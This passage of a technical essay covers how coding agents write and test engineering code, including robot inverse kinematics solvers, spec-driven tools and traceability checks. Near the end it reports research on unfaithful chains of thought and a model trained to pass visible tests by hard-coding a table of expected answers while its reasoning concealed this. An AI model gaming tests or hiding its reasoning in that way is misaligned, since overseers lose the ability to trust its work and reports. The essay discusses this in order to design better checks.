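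They then asked the model for small changes to a to-do app of about 100 lines, running each request twice. When asked to add a validation check to a single module, the model edited all four files in one of the two runs. In another test, it wrote a clean new module for statistics but read another module's private data directly, although a public function was available. With a specification in the project folder, the model kept the validation change to one file and did not read the private data directly. Adding "Respect modularity" to a different request reduced the number of edited files, but the model edited only one file when it was also told to implement nothing beyond what the prompt explicitly requested.

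Two runs per request with one 2025 model are weak evidence about current models, and the specification language came from Graciolli's company. The faults are still worth looking for in engineering code. In the arm program, the equivalent of reading private data would be code that writes an angle into a joint without calling `set_angle`. The class diagram would look the same, but the program would no longer enforce the limits.

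### From a drawing to a specification

Experts often draw a system before they describe it in words. Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, present Sketch2DES, which turns such drawings into simulations of queues, for example in a call centre or a clinic. The simulations are discrete-event simulations, which jump from one event to the next, such as a caller's arrival or the end of a consultation. The process has three stages:

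1. A language model that can read images, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, describes the drawing under fixed headings. The description covers the activities, the staff for each, the arrival and service times, and the routes between activities. The prompt tells the model to flag anything illegible instead of guessing.
2. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, turns the description into JSON, a structured text format. A program checks the result against a schema, a set of rules about what the file may contain. One rule is that the probabilities of all routes out of an activity must add up to one. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to four times.
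3. A rule-based program converts the JSON into a model for the simulation package Ciw. It uses no language model, so the same specification always gives the same simulation.

A person can review the description after the first stage. After the second, they can review the JSON, a network diagram drawn from it, and tables of the time distributions, staff numbers and routing probabilities.

One example is a call centre that receives 100 calls an hour. Thirteen operators spend 5 to 10 minutes on each call, most often 7, and pass 40% of callers to one of 11 nurses, who spend 10 to 20 minutes with each. A manager can compare these numbers with the real call centre and check whether they are consistent with each other. The average call takes about 7.3 minutes, so 100 calls an hour should keep 12.2 of the 13 operators busy, or 94%. Forty 15-minute consultations an hour should occupy 10 of the 11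 nurses, or 91%. The simulation gave 94.0% and 90.9%.

Monks and colleagues tested the process on eight diagrams, five of them drawn by hand, with 50 runs each. Other language models judged 389 of the 400 descriptions correct, and a human reviewer agreed with all 25 judgments sampled. Given a correct description, the second stage succeeded in all 80 runs with Gemma and all 80 with another model. The whole process produced the expected simulation in 388 of 400 runs, or 97%. Every run finished, so the 12 wrong simulations had all passed the schema check.

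The most common error was a misread route, usually in hand-drawn networks where an arrow loops back to an earlier activity. The largest network, with ten activities, was generated correctly in 45 of 50 runs, and a computer-drawn network with three loops was correct every time. A person can easily find these errors by comparing the generated diagram with the original drawing, but a schema can't detect them because an arrow to the wrong activity is still valid.

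Monks and colleagues say they have not automated conceptual validation, the judgment that the model represents the intended system. They consider human review essential but left it out of the evaluation, so the 97% describes drafts before anyone has checked them. It is unknown how many of the 12 errors a reviewer would have caught. They suggest running the process twice and having a person check any differences, but this would miss an error if both runs misread an arrow in the same way. They also prepared the test diagrams themselves, and real sketches may be less complete. The current format leaves out common features such as staff schedules and priority queues.

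### Restructuring a library so that a model can write for it

Sketch2DES doesn't need a model to write simulation code because it supports only one kind of simulation. Most engineering projects need new code, and a model can write it only if it can find out how the existing code works. *cuRoboV2* reports that coding assistants had trouble doing this with the first version of the library, and it identifies four problems besides the missing array shapes.

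| First version | Effect on the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in separate files that the program loaded as it ran | Could not find out which options existed | Settings in the code, with types and documented defaults |
| Long import paths and obscure class names | Invented imports that did not exist | Short, consistent names such as Robot and Kinematics |
| Files of 460 lines on average, the longest 4,427 | Worked with incomplete context | Files of 254 lines on average, the longest 1,643 |
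| 264 tests with no descriptions | Had no examples to learn from | 3,978 tests, arranged like the source code |

The developers say these changes help human researchers just as much. Visible settings matter especially to reviewers, because experts can't question a default tolerance that appears only in a file they never open.

During the restructuring, the model wrote 6–18% of the added code. In the next two phases, its share rose to 50% and then 73%. But the developers switched from Claude Sonnet to the more capable Claude Opus at the start of those phases, and the work changed from restructuring old code to writing new modules. The developers credit the increase to both the new structure and the new model, but without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The share of code a model writes also doesn't show how much of it is correct.

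One module they describe shows how a readable artifact can guide code that few people could review. It computes inverse dynamics, the torques a robot needs for a given motion. A researcher wrote the calculation in about 400 lines of ordinary Python and tested it on a robot with two joints. The model then derived the calculation's gradients, wrote tests that compared both with an established dynamics library, and translated the calculation and gradients into about 800 lines of code for graphics processors.

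An expert in mechanics could follow the Python version. The model's reported misjudgments came later, during work to speed up the translated code. It misread the compiler's intermediate output and tried to reduce the code's use of a hardware resource when that use was already low. Reviewing the physics would not have caught these mistakes, and a researcher who understood the hardware had to correct them.

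### Requirements, designs and task lists in coding tools

General-purpose coding tools now produce written plans as a standard feature. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes how this works in Spec Kit, the company's open-source toolkit. The user describes what to build and why, and the coding agent writes the full specification. The user then gives the technical direction, and the agent writes a plan and breaks it into tasks, which it then implements. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes another file, the "constitution", which holds rules for the whole project. For a robot program, this file would be a good place to require radians and metres throughout.

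Amazon's Kiro produces three files, for requirements, design and tasks. According to Kiro's documentation, the requirements use EARS, a notation with fixed sentence patterns. For the arm, a requirement might be "WHEN the target is more than two metres from the base, THE SYSTEM SHALL return no solutions". An engineer can judge that without reading code. Once the user confirms the requirements, Kiro generates the design, including data models, interfaces and a testing strategy. The user is then supposed to review the technical approach and confirm that it is feasible.

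In both tools, the user approves the documents, and the user may not be an expert in the subject. Kiro lets users comment on exact passages, but they can also approve a document in a few seconds. One of Kiro's guides says that after reading the design, the user can type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on. Kiro also has a Quick Spec option that generates all three documents in one pass, with no approval in between.

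In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such tools by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built one, and analysing online discussions and 266 active public repositories. Most of the tool users read specifications only in part or had other AI agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where review was a team activity. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on them. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures don't show how closely anyone read them.

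Spec Kit's makers instruct users to keep technical details out of the specification, but a language model classified 77.6% of the specifications in the sample as containing some. A domain expert then has to pick out the requirements from among class names and library versions.

Most interviewees felt that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that had used the method for months wrote online that it could not prove that the code had improved. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from people working out what they want before they delegate. If so, the plan modes in agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, which produce a plan before any code, should help for the same reason. Nobody has tested this explanation.

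Other studies of Spec Kit also report problems with the agents. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which proposes an alternative, cites reports that the toolkit generates too much text and that agents often ignore detailed instructions. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, found that agents working in large projects invent functions that don't exist. They added automatic checks that compare the documents from each stage with the code. Over 128 runs, a language model's ratings of quality rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. This gain is small, and it doesn't show whether a person would have found the documents easier to review.

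Agarwal and colleagues also warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. For example, an agent that takes b as the angle from the horizontal would write consistent documents and pass its own tests. Most interviewees who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but this kind of involvement takes modest effort. An engineer could add the straight-arm check from the derivation to the arm's requirements.

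## Helper functions built and tested one at a time

Helper functions are the first thing the procedure produces that someone can run. An engineer who can't follow the code of `Solver.solve` can still give it the target (1, 1) and check whether it returns both pairs of angles. Testing each helper before other code calls it also makes faults easier to trace. But the tests have to check for missing answers as well as wrong ones, and missing answers are harder to find.

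### Early ways of using helper functions

In *Code as Policies* (Liang et al., 2022), a language model can write the main program before the functions it depends on. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (Parikka and Pieters, 2025) describes the steps and applies them to a voice-controlled industrial robot. The prompt leads the model to call functions that don't exist yet. Software then finds the undefined functions and prompts the model again to define them. When a user told the robot to move down a little and then draw a circle with a 35 mm radius, the model wrote a main function with two calls and a separate function for each movement.

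These steps give a person small, named functions to test, but they don't require anyone to test them. The robot's users can also save generated code under a name and reuse it. One saved function is supposed to announce that all parts are present if the camera sees a pipe and a cover, and otherwise name what is missing. In the published code, a robot that finds neither part reports both as missing and then announces "All parts found!" A later routine reuses this function to check for parts. One test with both parts out of view would have revealed the fault before anyone reused the function.

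In *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023), Vemprala and colleagues reversed the order by having people write the function library first and list the permitted functions in the prompt, so the model only had to arrange the calls. Each function wraps existing software. For example, `move_to(x, y, z)` might start a motion planner that avoids obstacles. When they asked the model to build larger steps from the same library, it wrote new functions such as `get_ingredients` and `heat_pan`.

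Engineers can test such a library once, using ordinary methods. If a new program then fails, the likely cause is the order of the calls or the values passed to them, as in the omelette program described earlier. This approach doesn't help an engineer whose library lacks the function that matters most, such as an inverse kinematics solver for a new robot.

### Dividing the work between an expert and an agent

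Hai-Jun Su, a mechanical engineer at Ohio State University, used language models to write such solvers for industrial robots with six rotating joints. The two main kinds of solver are numerical and analytical. A numerical solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step, which produces at most one set of joint angles per guess and sometimes none. An analytical solver uses formulas that give every set of angles in a predictable time, but someone has to derive the formulas, which Su calls tedious and error-prone.

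An agent that isn't told how to solve the inverse kinematics may well do it numerically. In the household tasks that Zhang and colleagues gave to coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 used a numerical solution in 24 of its 27 programs, 18 of them with a standard least-squares routine. This was reasonable because the tasks needed only one workable pose, but an engineer who needs every pose has to ask for them all.

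*Analytical Solvers for Common Algebraic Equations Arising in Kinematics Problems* (Su, 2025) rules out numerical iteration for this reason. It also rules out general methods for polynomial systems, which can find every solution but are too slow or unstable for this purpose.

*Deriving Analytical Inverse Kinematics of 6R Robots with Three Parallel Joints* (Su, 2027) describes a procedure in which an expert supplies the robot's geometric parameters, a strategy for splitting the problem and a plan for validating the result. A coding agent derives the forward kinematics symbolically, splits the problem using that strategy, writes the code and revises it until the tests pass. The agent first writes a small library of helper functions, then uses it to write the robot's solver.

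The expert's strategy can be as short as "the last three axes meet at a point, so find the position before the orientation". That sentence is easy to check against a drawing of the robot, and it saves the agent from searching for a way to solve for six unknown angles at once.

### The four helper solvers

The library rests on the observation that the same few kinds of equation keep turning up when engineers split an inverse kinematics problem.

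| Function | What it solves | Most solutions listed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `solve_trig_eq` | a cos θ + b sin θ + c = 0 | 2 | Convert to a quadratic equation |
| `solve_trig_sys_single` | Two linear equations in cos θ and sin θ | 1 | Solve for both, then check that their squares add up to one |
| `solve_trig_sys` | Two linear equations in the cosines and sines of two angles | 4 | Eliminate one angle, then solve a fourth-degree equation for the other |
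| `solve_bilinear_sys` | As above, but with products such as cos θ₁ sin θ₂ | 8 | Eliminate one angle, then find the other from the eigenvalues of a matrix |

The two-link arm is an example of the third kind. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both measured from the x-axis, its equations are cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ = x and sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ = y.

The functions also call one another. `solve_trig_sys_single` normally needs two independent equations. If one equation is a multiple of the other, the function passes a single equation to `solve_trig_eq`. The two larger solvers use `solve_trig_sys_single` to recover an angle, and `solve_trig_sys` also calls `solve_trig_eq` directly in some special cases. A fault in `solve_trig_eq`, the smallest function, can therefore affect all of them.

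The list of maximum solutions gives one for `solve_trig_sys_single`, but Su's description of the function allows two when the equations are not independent. This is an interface problem of the kind described in the previous section, because a programmer who relied on the list could write calling code that keeps only the first solution.

### The prompt for one helper

Su starts with an informal description of the task, the mathematical method, the tests and the files he wants. A language model rewrites this as a precise specification with four parts, which then goes to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex 5.1. The specification for `solve_trig_eq` contains the following:

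| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | The model is to act as an expert in mathematics and numerical analysis who works on equations from robot kinematics |
| Task | Solve a cos x + b sin x + c = 0 in Python, using the substitution t = tan(x/2) |
| Requirements | Handle every special case. Return all real solutions, at most two, sorted and between −π and π, with a flag for the case where any angle works. Put each candidate back into the original equation. Explain the derivation. Run fixed edge cases, then at least 1,000 random equations built from known answers. Use only Python's standard library |
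| Deliverables | One module with the solver and its test routine |

Each helper therefore comes from a single prompt, and the modularity comes from dividing the code into helpers. Su reports that simple solvers usually work on the first attempt, while some need further prompts to fix special cases or to derive equations with an algebra program. He describes the chance of first-attempt success as high but gives no figure. He also reports that successful attempts consistently met the requirements, but this gives little indication of how many attempts failed.

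The expert decides what kinds of test to run, while the agent chooses the edge cases and writes down the answers it expects.

### How a correct method can lose an answer

The two-link arm shows how this can happen. Here, θ is the angle of the first link from the x-axis, and a, b and c are the coefficients in `solve_trig_eq`, not joint angles.

Suppose the target is (−1, −1), below and to the left of the base. The elbow is at (cos θ, sin θ) and must be one metre from the target, so:

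(cos θ + 1)² + (sin θ + 1)² = 1

Multiplying this out and using cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 gives:

cos θ + sin θ + 1 = 0

This is the helper's equation with a = b = c = 1. Its two solutions are easy to see in a sketch. At θ = −90°, the first link points down and the second points left. At θ = 180°, the first points left and the second points down.

The method in the prompt uses t = tan(θ/2), for which cos θ = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and sin θ = 2t/(1 + t²). Substituting these and multiplying by 1 + t² turns the general equation into a quadratic:

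(c − a)t² + 2bt + (a + c) = 0

With a = b = c = 1, the t² term disappears, leaving 2t + 2 = 0, so t = −1 and θ = −90°. The other solution, θ = 180°, is missing because half of it is 90°, whose tangent is infinite, so no value of t corresponds to it.

Substituting θ = 180° into the original equation gives c − a = 0, so 180° is a solution exactly when a = c. The t² term also disappears exactly when a = c, so code that doesn't handle this case separately will miss 180° whenever it is a solution.

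Substituting the solver's answers back into the equation won't reveal a missing answer, because this only tests the answers the solver returns. The solver returns −90°, which passes because cos(−90°) + sin(−90°) + 1 = 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. If a sign error had produced 90° instead, the check would reject it because the sum would be 2.

Random tests won't help much either. Two coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never equal, so a faulty solver would very probably pass even a million random tests. In practice, equal coefficients are much more common, because people choose targets with round coordinates and park robots with their joints at multiples of 90°. A tester could imitate this by drawing some of the angles from multiples of 15°. There are 24 of these in a full turn, so 1,000 draws would land on 180° about 40 times.

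Su's own description of the method has the same gap. When a = c, it gives one solution if b is not zero. If b is zero, it gives no solution unless a + c is also zero. The target (−2, 0) leads to cos θ + 1 = 0, so a solver that followed this description would report that the arm can't reach the target, although it can by stretching straight out to the left.

The generated code may be better than the description. The prompt requires the agent to test special cases, and the method for `solve_bilinear_sys` explicitly accepts solutions at 180°. But Su's published numerical examples cover only the two larger solvers, so they don't show how `solve_trig_eq` behaves when a = c.

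### Edge tests with known answers

Fixed edge tests can find the missing angle, provided that someone has worked out the right answers independently. An agent that believed there was only one solution for a = b = c = 1 would write a test that expects one, and the faulty solver would pass. The expert should supply the expected answers. For this helper, a sketch of the arm is enough to find them:

| Equation | Position of the arm | Correct answer |
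|---|---|---|
| cos θ + sin θ + 1 = 0 | Target (−1, −1) | −90° and 180° |
| cos θ + 1 = 0 | Target (−2, 0), arm stretched to the left | 180° |
| cos θ − 1 = 0 | Target (2, 0), arm stretched to the right | 0° |
| cos θ + sin θ + 2 = 0 | Target (−2, −2), out of reach | None |
| 0 = 0 | Target (0, 0), arm folded back to the base | Any angle |
| 1 = 0 | Target (0, 0), with links of different lengths | None |

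There is also a way to find out how many answers to expect without solving the equation. As θ goes through a full turn, a cos θ + b sin θ rises and falls once between −√(a² + b²) and +√(a² + b²). It therefore equals −c twice if a² + b² is greater than c², once if they are equal and never if a² + b² is smaller. (If a and b are both zero, the last two rows of the table apply.)

For the target (−1, −1), a² + b² is 2 and c² is 1, so there must be two solutions, and a solver that returns only one has failed. The program could make this comparison every time it calls the helper, with a small allowance for rounding when the two values are nearly equal. It would then catch a missing solution while running, even if the tests had missed the error.

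A different formula avoids the gap altogether:

θ = atan2(b, a) ± arccos(−c / √(a² + b²))

With a = b = c = 1, this gives 45° ± 135°, or 180° and −90°, with no special treatment, so the difficulty comes from the substitution Su prescribed in the prompt. An expert's strategy can introduce a special case even when the agent follows it correctly, so the strategy needs checking too.

Strict checks can remove correct answers. Suppose c and a differ by only about 10⁻¹². The standard quadratic formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a very small one, which can turn rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ into an error of roughly 10⁻⁴ radians. If the solver discards every candidate that misses the equation by more than 10⁻⁹, it will discard a valid solution because it was computed slightly inaccurately. This is why the prompt's requirement to handle very small coefficients matters.

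The solver can also return duplicates, because the prompt allows angles from −π to π inclusive, and −180° and 180° are the same direction. In one of Su's examples for `solve_bilinear_sys`, the solver returns two solutions, with θ₁ = −3.1416 and θ₁ = 3.1416. The second angle is 0.7 in both, so they describe the same pose. A test that only counts solutions can pass when a duplicate takes the place of a missing solution. The contract should include only one end of the range.

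### Solving two families of robots

Many six-joint robots, though not all, have a geometry that allows analytical solutions of this kind. Donald Pieper showed in the 1960s that such a solution exists if three neighbouring axes at one end of the robot meet at a point, or if three consecutive axes in the middle are parallel. Elias and Wen (2022) consider it important for solvers to use such intersecting and parallel axes, because doing so makes the calculation faster. Su's two solvers cover one family of each type, and he estimates that the two families together include over 90% of industrial manipulators.

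In the first family, the axes of joints 4, 5 and 6 meet at a point called the wrist centre. These joints can turn the tool in any direction without moving that point, so its position depends only on the first three joints. *LLM-Assisted Human-AI Development of Analytical Inverse Kinematics Solvers* (Su, 2026), a set of conference slides, gives the steps:

1. The solver removes the fixed offsets at the base and the tool, and finds where the wrist centre has to be.
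2. It forms two equations in θ₁ and θ₃ and solves them with `solve_trig_sys`, which returns up to four pairs.
3. For each pair, it finds θ₂ with `solve_trig_sys_single`.
4. It finds two possible values of θ₅, and then θ₄ and θ₆.
5. It puts every complete set of six angles, of which there can be eight, into the forward kinematics.

On a typical wrist, the axes of joints 4 and 6 lie along the same line when sin θ₅ is zero, so turning one joint can make up for turning the other. The solver then fixes one of these two angles and solves for the other. Infinitely many solutions exist, and the solver can return only a sample of them, so a contract that specifies "all solutions" has to define what the solver returns in this case.

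In the second family, joints 2, 3 and 4 have parallel axes, as on many collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Turning these joints can't change the direction of their axes or move anything along that direction. Each fact gives an equation that holds for any angles of these joints. The two equations contain only θ₁ and θ₆, and `solve_bilinear_sys` solves them.

Once the solver has found θ₅, the remaining problem lies in a plane. Its equations include px = a₂ cos θ₂ + a₃ cos(θ₂ + θ₃), where a₂ and a₃ are link lengths and px is a coordinate of the point to reach. This is the same problem as the two-link arm, so θ₃ has two values, one for each way the elbow can bend. The engineer can reuse the checks from that derivation, including the straight-arm limit.

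The forward kinematics check at the end catches wrong answers, including those produced by a helper, but it doesn't detect missing ones. In one special case, `solve_trig_sys` gets two values of θ₁ from `solve_trig_eq` and finds up to two values of the other angle for each. If `solve_trig_eq` misses one of its two answers, two of the four pairs are lost. On a robot with a spherical wrist, each pair leads to two wrist positions, so four of the eight poses would be missing, and the remaining four would still pass every check.

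### What the 100% success rate covers

Su tested both solvers on robots from a catalogue of industrial models and on robots with randomly generated geometry. His project page reports these results:

| Family | Robots | Poses per robot | Success | Average time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical wrist | 723 industrial | 10 | 100% | 1.22 ms | 2.19 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Spherical wrist | 1,000 random | 20 | 100% | 1.17 ms | 2.68 × 10⁻¹¹ |
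| Parallel joints | 119 industrial | 10 | 100% | 1.79 ms | 3.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Parallel joints | 100 random | 10 | 100% | 1.12 ms | 1.82 × 10⁻⁹ |

The tests cover 29,420 poses in total. The errors are in metres, so the largest is a few millionths of a millimetre, far too small to matter on a factory floor. (In the abstract of the paper on parallel joints, Su puts the errors below 10⁻⁹, slightly lower than the table shows.) The times are for Python code on an ordinary desktop computer.

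The industrial robots are a useful addition to the random ones because manufacturers tend to use right angles and leave out offsets, which makes some coefficients zero or equal. Random geometry rarely does that. The industrial robots' poses were still random, so they would seldom produce a solution with a joint at exactly 180°.

Neither the project page nor the slides define success. According to the slides, every solution the solver returned had to pass a forward kinematics check. If that was the whole criterion, a solver that found only one of eight correct poses would still score 100%. The slides list completeness among the things the stress tests examined, but they don't explain how Su determined how many solutions there should be. The results are therefore strong evidence that the solvers' answers are correct, but weaker evidence that none are missing.

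Su tested the helpers separately. He ran `solve_trig_sys` on 100,000 random systems and made 15% of them special cases, a sensible way to reach inputs that random numbers would miss. The solver found an average of 2.94 solutions per system. He again reports a 100% success rate without defining it, and the average can't show whether the solver missed a solution in any particular system.

Su (2026), in the tutorial *The Use of AI in Kinematics*, recommends better tests of completeness, which are comparing the number of solutions with a known count and planting solutions in advance. To plant one, the tester picks a set of joint angles, calculates where the hand would be and checks that the solver returns the original angles among its answers. If a solver always misses one of eight solutions, and the planted one is equally likely to be any of them, the test will catch the error about one time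 in eight.

Testing with planted solutions can reveal a loss that happens often, but it misses one that happens only at exact values such as 180°, unless the tester plants those values. The general methods that Su ruled out as too slow could help with this. His slides list running times of seconds to minutes, which is too long for controlling a robot but acceptable for an overnight test that compares the two lists of solutions.

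### Speed, single prompts and reading

Su writes in the abstract that the process produced working code "in minutes rather than weeks", and the Intelligent Design and Robotics Laboratory's *Research Highlight* repeats the claim. The minutes appear to be the time the agent needs once it has a finished prompt, since Su gives the same figure for generating a helper. If so, the figure leaves out the time spent devising the strategy, refining the prompts and deciding what to test. Su doesn't report who took weeks over the same solver, or how anyone measured that time, in the abstract, on the project page or in the slides. The size of the saving is therefore a guess, although a saving is plausible for an expert who would otherwise do pages of algebra by hand.

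These accounts don't compare the approach with single-prompt generation either, so readers can't tell how much the helper functions, the expert's strategy and letting the agent revise its code until the tests passed each contributed to the success. Su reports that refined prompts greatly reduced the number of exchanges with the agent, but again gives no counts.

*LLM-IK* (Rice, Saad and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem. It extracts a robot's geometry from its description file, divides the chain of joints into smaller problems in several ways, and gives the model feedback as it works. The paper reports solving robots with up to six joints, more accurately and faster than three existing programs, IKFast, TRAC-IK and IKPy. That comparison shows that the resulting solvers are good, but not what splitting the problem contributed.

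Rice and colleagues describe their solutions as human-readable, but Su's procedure relies much less on people reading the code. The agent revises each helper until the helper passes every test or the agent reaches a limit on attempts, and the solvers then use the helpers as black boxes. He doesn't describe any step where a person approves the derivation before the agent writes code. The expert's judgment goes into the strategy and the choice of tests.

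For much of the algebra, this is a reasonable choice. One coefficient of the fourth-degree equation in `solve_trig_sys` is a sum of 23 products, and a reader could easily overlook a wrong subscript among them. A few random tests would expose the error because the resulting angles would not satisfy the original equations. However, random tests do not catch the missing 180°, while a reader who knows that tan 90° is infinite can find the problem in two lines of text.

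People also need to read the test results. Su's example of a system with eight solutions lists eight pairs of angles that include 0.1234, 1.2345, 2.3456 and 0.6789. These look more like placeholders than calculated values, although the accompanying text gives a maximum error of 6.57 × 10⁻¹⁵. The solver may still be correct, but an engineer who wanted to rely on the example could check whether the printed angles satisfy the two equations.

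## Checking that the final code follows what the expert approved

An expert's approval of an equation doesn't cover code that doesn't follow it. Suppose an engineer approves the equations for the two-link arm, x = cos a + cos(a + b) and y = sin a + sin(a + b). The model then writes `Robot.hand_position` with cos(b) and sin(b) in place of cos(a + b) and sin(a + b).

A single test can miss it too. For the approved solution (0°, 90°), the faulty code correctly returns (1, 1) as the hand's position, because adding a makes no difference when a is zero. The other approved solution, (90°, −90°), should also give (1, 1), but the code returns (0, 0), the base of the arm.

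The mistake in `hand_position` may cause a symptom in a different function. If `Solver.solve` finds both solutions and then checks each one by calling `hand_position`, it will discard (90°, −90°) and report only one pose. An engineer who noticed the missing pose would probably look for the mistake in the solver, which is correct.

### Requested artifacts and chains of thought

Many models write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. It can look much like a derivation, but people read it to find out how the model reached its answer, so it misleads them if the model reached the answer some other way. A derivation that an engineer requests doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. Even if the model memorised the arm's equations and wrote the steps afterwards, the engineer can still check each step and compare the code with the derivation's result.

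Evidence is mixed on whether chains of thought match what models do. In some experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes a factor that the chain of thought gave as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and a finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

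*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma3-4B, a small model, was trained to write programs that pass a set of visible tests. With ordinary training, the model often wrote a lookup table of the expected answers, while its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging. Three changes to the training made the model mention the table more often, but didn't necessarily stop it from using one. A reviewer who read only the reasoning could have missed the table, but comparing the program with an approved equation would have shown that the equation wasn't there.

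### How often code departs from the stated plan

In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,023 programs that OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini 2.0 model wrote for tasks from open-source software projects, along with the reasoning that preceded each program. When the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the programs still contained errors, mainly because the models had not followed their own steps. Of the correct programs, 11.9% were preceded by reasoning that contained errors.

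These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The second kind of mismatch is still worth checking for, even though the program works. If a model silently corrects a mistake in an approved derivation, the derivation no longer describes the program, and the mistake may return when someone generates the code again.

More recent models also have trouble carrying out a change that someone has specified exactly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, asked models to speed up slow functions written in C. In one version of the test, the prompt named the change to make. A program then checked whether the new function behaved correctly on nine input configurations and whether the structure of its code showed the requested change. On average, 22 models met both conditions in 45.6% of attempts, and the best reached 70.0%.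 Without guidance on what to change, the average was 35.5%.

The true rates may be higher, because the checker can overlook a valid way of making the change. Some failures were ordinary bugs. Even so, models removed redundant calculations in 62% of attempts but changed how a program stored its data in only 34%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 90% and 51%. Code is more likely to depart from the plan when the plan affects many parts of the program.

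Engineers sometimes need to specify a method as well as a result. The helper `solve_trig_eq`, for example, is safer with the arccosine formula than with the half-angle substitution, which can lose the solution at 180°. If the engineer asks for the arccosine formula and the model uses the substitution instead, random tests will almost certainly pass. Someone has to read the code, or run a tool that examines its structure, to find out which method it uses.

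A plan and its code may match better when the model generates them together. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes a robot's path in response to instructions such as "stop near the table". The model returns a plan and Python code in a single response, which the researchers observed to be more consistent than generating them separately, though they give no figures. Users see the plan, the main parameters and a plot of the old and new paths, then ask for corrections.

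Generating the plan and the code together means the engineer can't approve the plan before the code exists. The two can also agree and both be wrong. An engineer who wants to approve the plan first can include the approved text, word for word, in the request for code. It's unclear from the remark about OVITA whether its separate requests did this, so the remark isn't strong evidence against asking for the plan first.

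A reviewer should judge whether the plan is sound separately from whether the code follows it. *ReCode* (2025) includes a prompt for a reviewing model to judge both. The model gives a separate verdict for code that doesn't follow the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In the arm project, the mechanical engineer judges the reasoning by approving the derivation. Tests, other tools or a programmer can then check whether the code implements it.

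### Tests based on the approved derivation

The expected results in a test should come from the approved equations. If an agent runs the faulty code and records the output as the expected result, the test will require (0, 0) for (90°, −90°) and will fail when someone corrects the code.

| a | b | Approved equations | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 90° | −90° | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
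| 90° | 0° | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 180° | 90° | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The distance between the correct and faulty positions is 2 |sin(a/2)| metres, whatever the value of b. It is zero when a is zero and only 1.7 cm when a is 1°. A test that accepts errors of up to 5 cm would therefore miss the fault whenever a is within about 3° of zero.

A test program can compare the output of `hand_position` with that of the approved equations at thousands of random pairs of angles. This would expose the fault almost immediately because most random values of a are far from zero. The tests also need hand-picked inputs to catch faults like the missing solution at 180°.

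The agent should not be able to edit these tests, and it's sensible to hide some of them from it. Otherwise, a model could pass by storing the expected answers, as Gemma3-4B did. Whoever writes the test program should type in the approved equations or import them from the approved file. If the test program instead calls `hand_position` to calculate the expected answer, it will only compare the function with itself.

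### Tracing equations to code and tests

A traceability table records where the program carries out each approved item and how someone checks it. For the arm, part of the table might look like this:

| Approved item | Code | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for the hand's position | `Robot.hand_position` | Comparison with the equations at random angles |
| Two solutions for the target (1, 1) | `Solver.solve` | Returns (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°) |
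| Link lengths, with file name and version | `Link` | Comparison of the loaded lengths with the file |

An empty cell in the second column means nobody can point to the code for an approved item, and an empty cell in the third means the item has no check. Engineers can also start from the code and look for functions that the table doesn't list. Such a function may be doing something no one approved, such as limiting the arm's speed.

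An entry in the table doesn't show that the code is correct. The faulty version of `hand_position` would still belong in the first row, next to the equations it gets wrong, and only the check in the third column can reveal the mismatch.

DO-178C, a safety standard for aircraft software published by the aviation standards body RTCA in 2011, has similar requirements. For all but the less critical software, it asks for links in both directions between requirements, more detailed requirements and source code. It also asks for links from requirements to tests and their results. It treats the code's compliance with the detailed requirements and its traceability to them as separate objectives. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer has to verify compliance.

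ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls for engineers to link each safety requirement to its source, to the lower-level requirement or design that fulfils it, and to its verification. For software, it also recommends back-to-back tests, which run a model and the code based on it with the same inputs and compare the results. Comparing `hand_position` with the approved equations is a small example of such a test. The current editions of both standards predate the widespread use of language models to write code, but an equation needs the same links and checks regardless of whether a person or a language model implements it.

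### Changes after approval

Suppose the arm's sensors report each link's angle from the horizontal, so the engineer changes the definition of b to match. The correct equations become x = cos a + cos b and y = sin a + sin b. This change reverses which of the two versions of the code is correct.

Other parts of the program depend on the same definition. The elbow's bend is now b − a, so a function that compares b with the elbow's limits will allow some impossible poses and reject some valid ones. For the target (1, 1), the second solution changes from (90°, −90°) to (90°, 0°), but the first is still (0°, 90°), so a test that uses only the first will pass even if part of the program follows the old definition.

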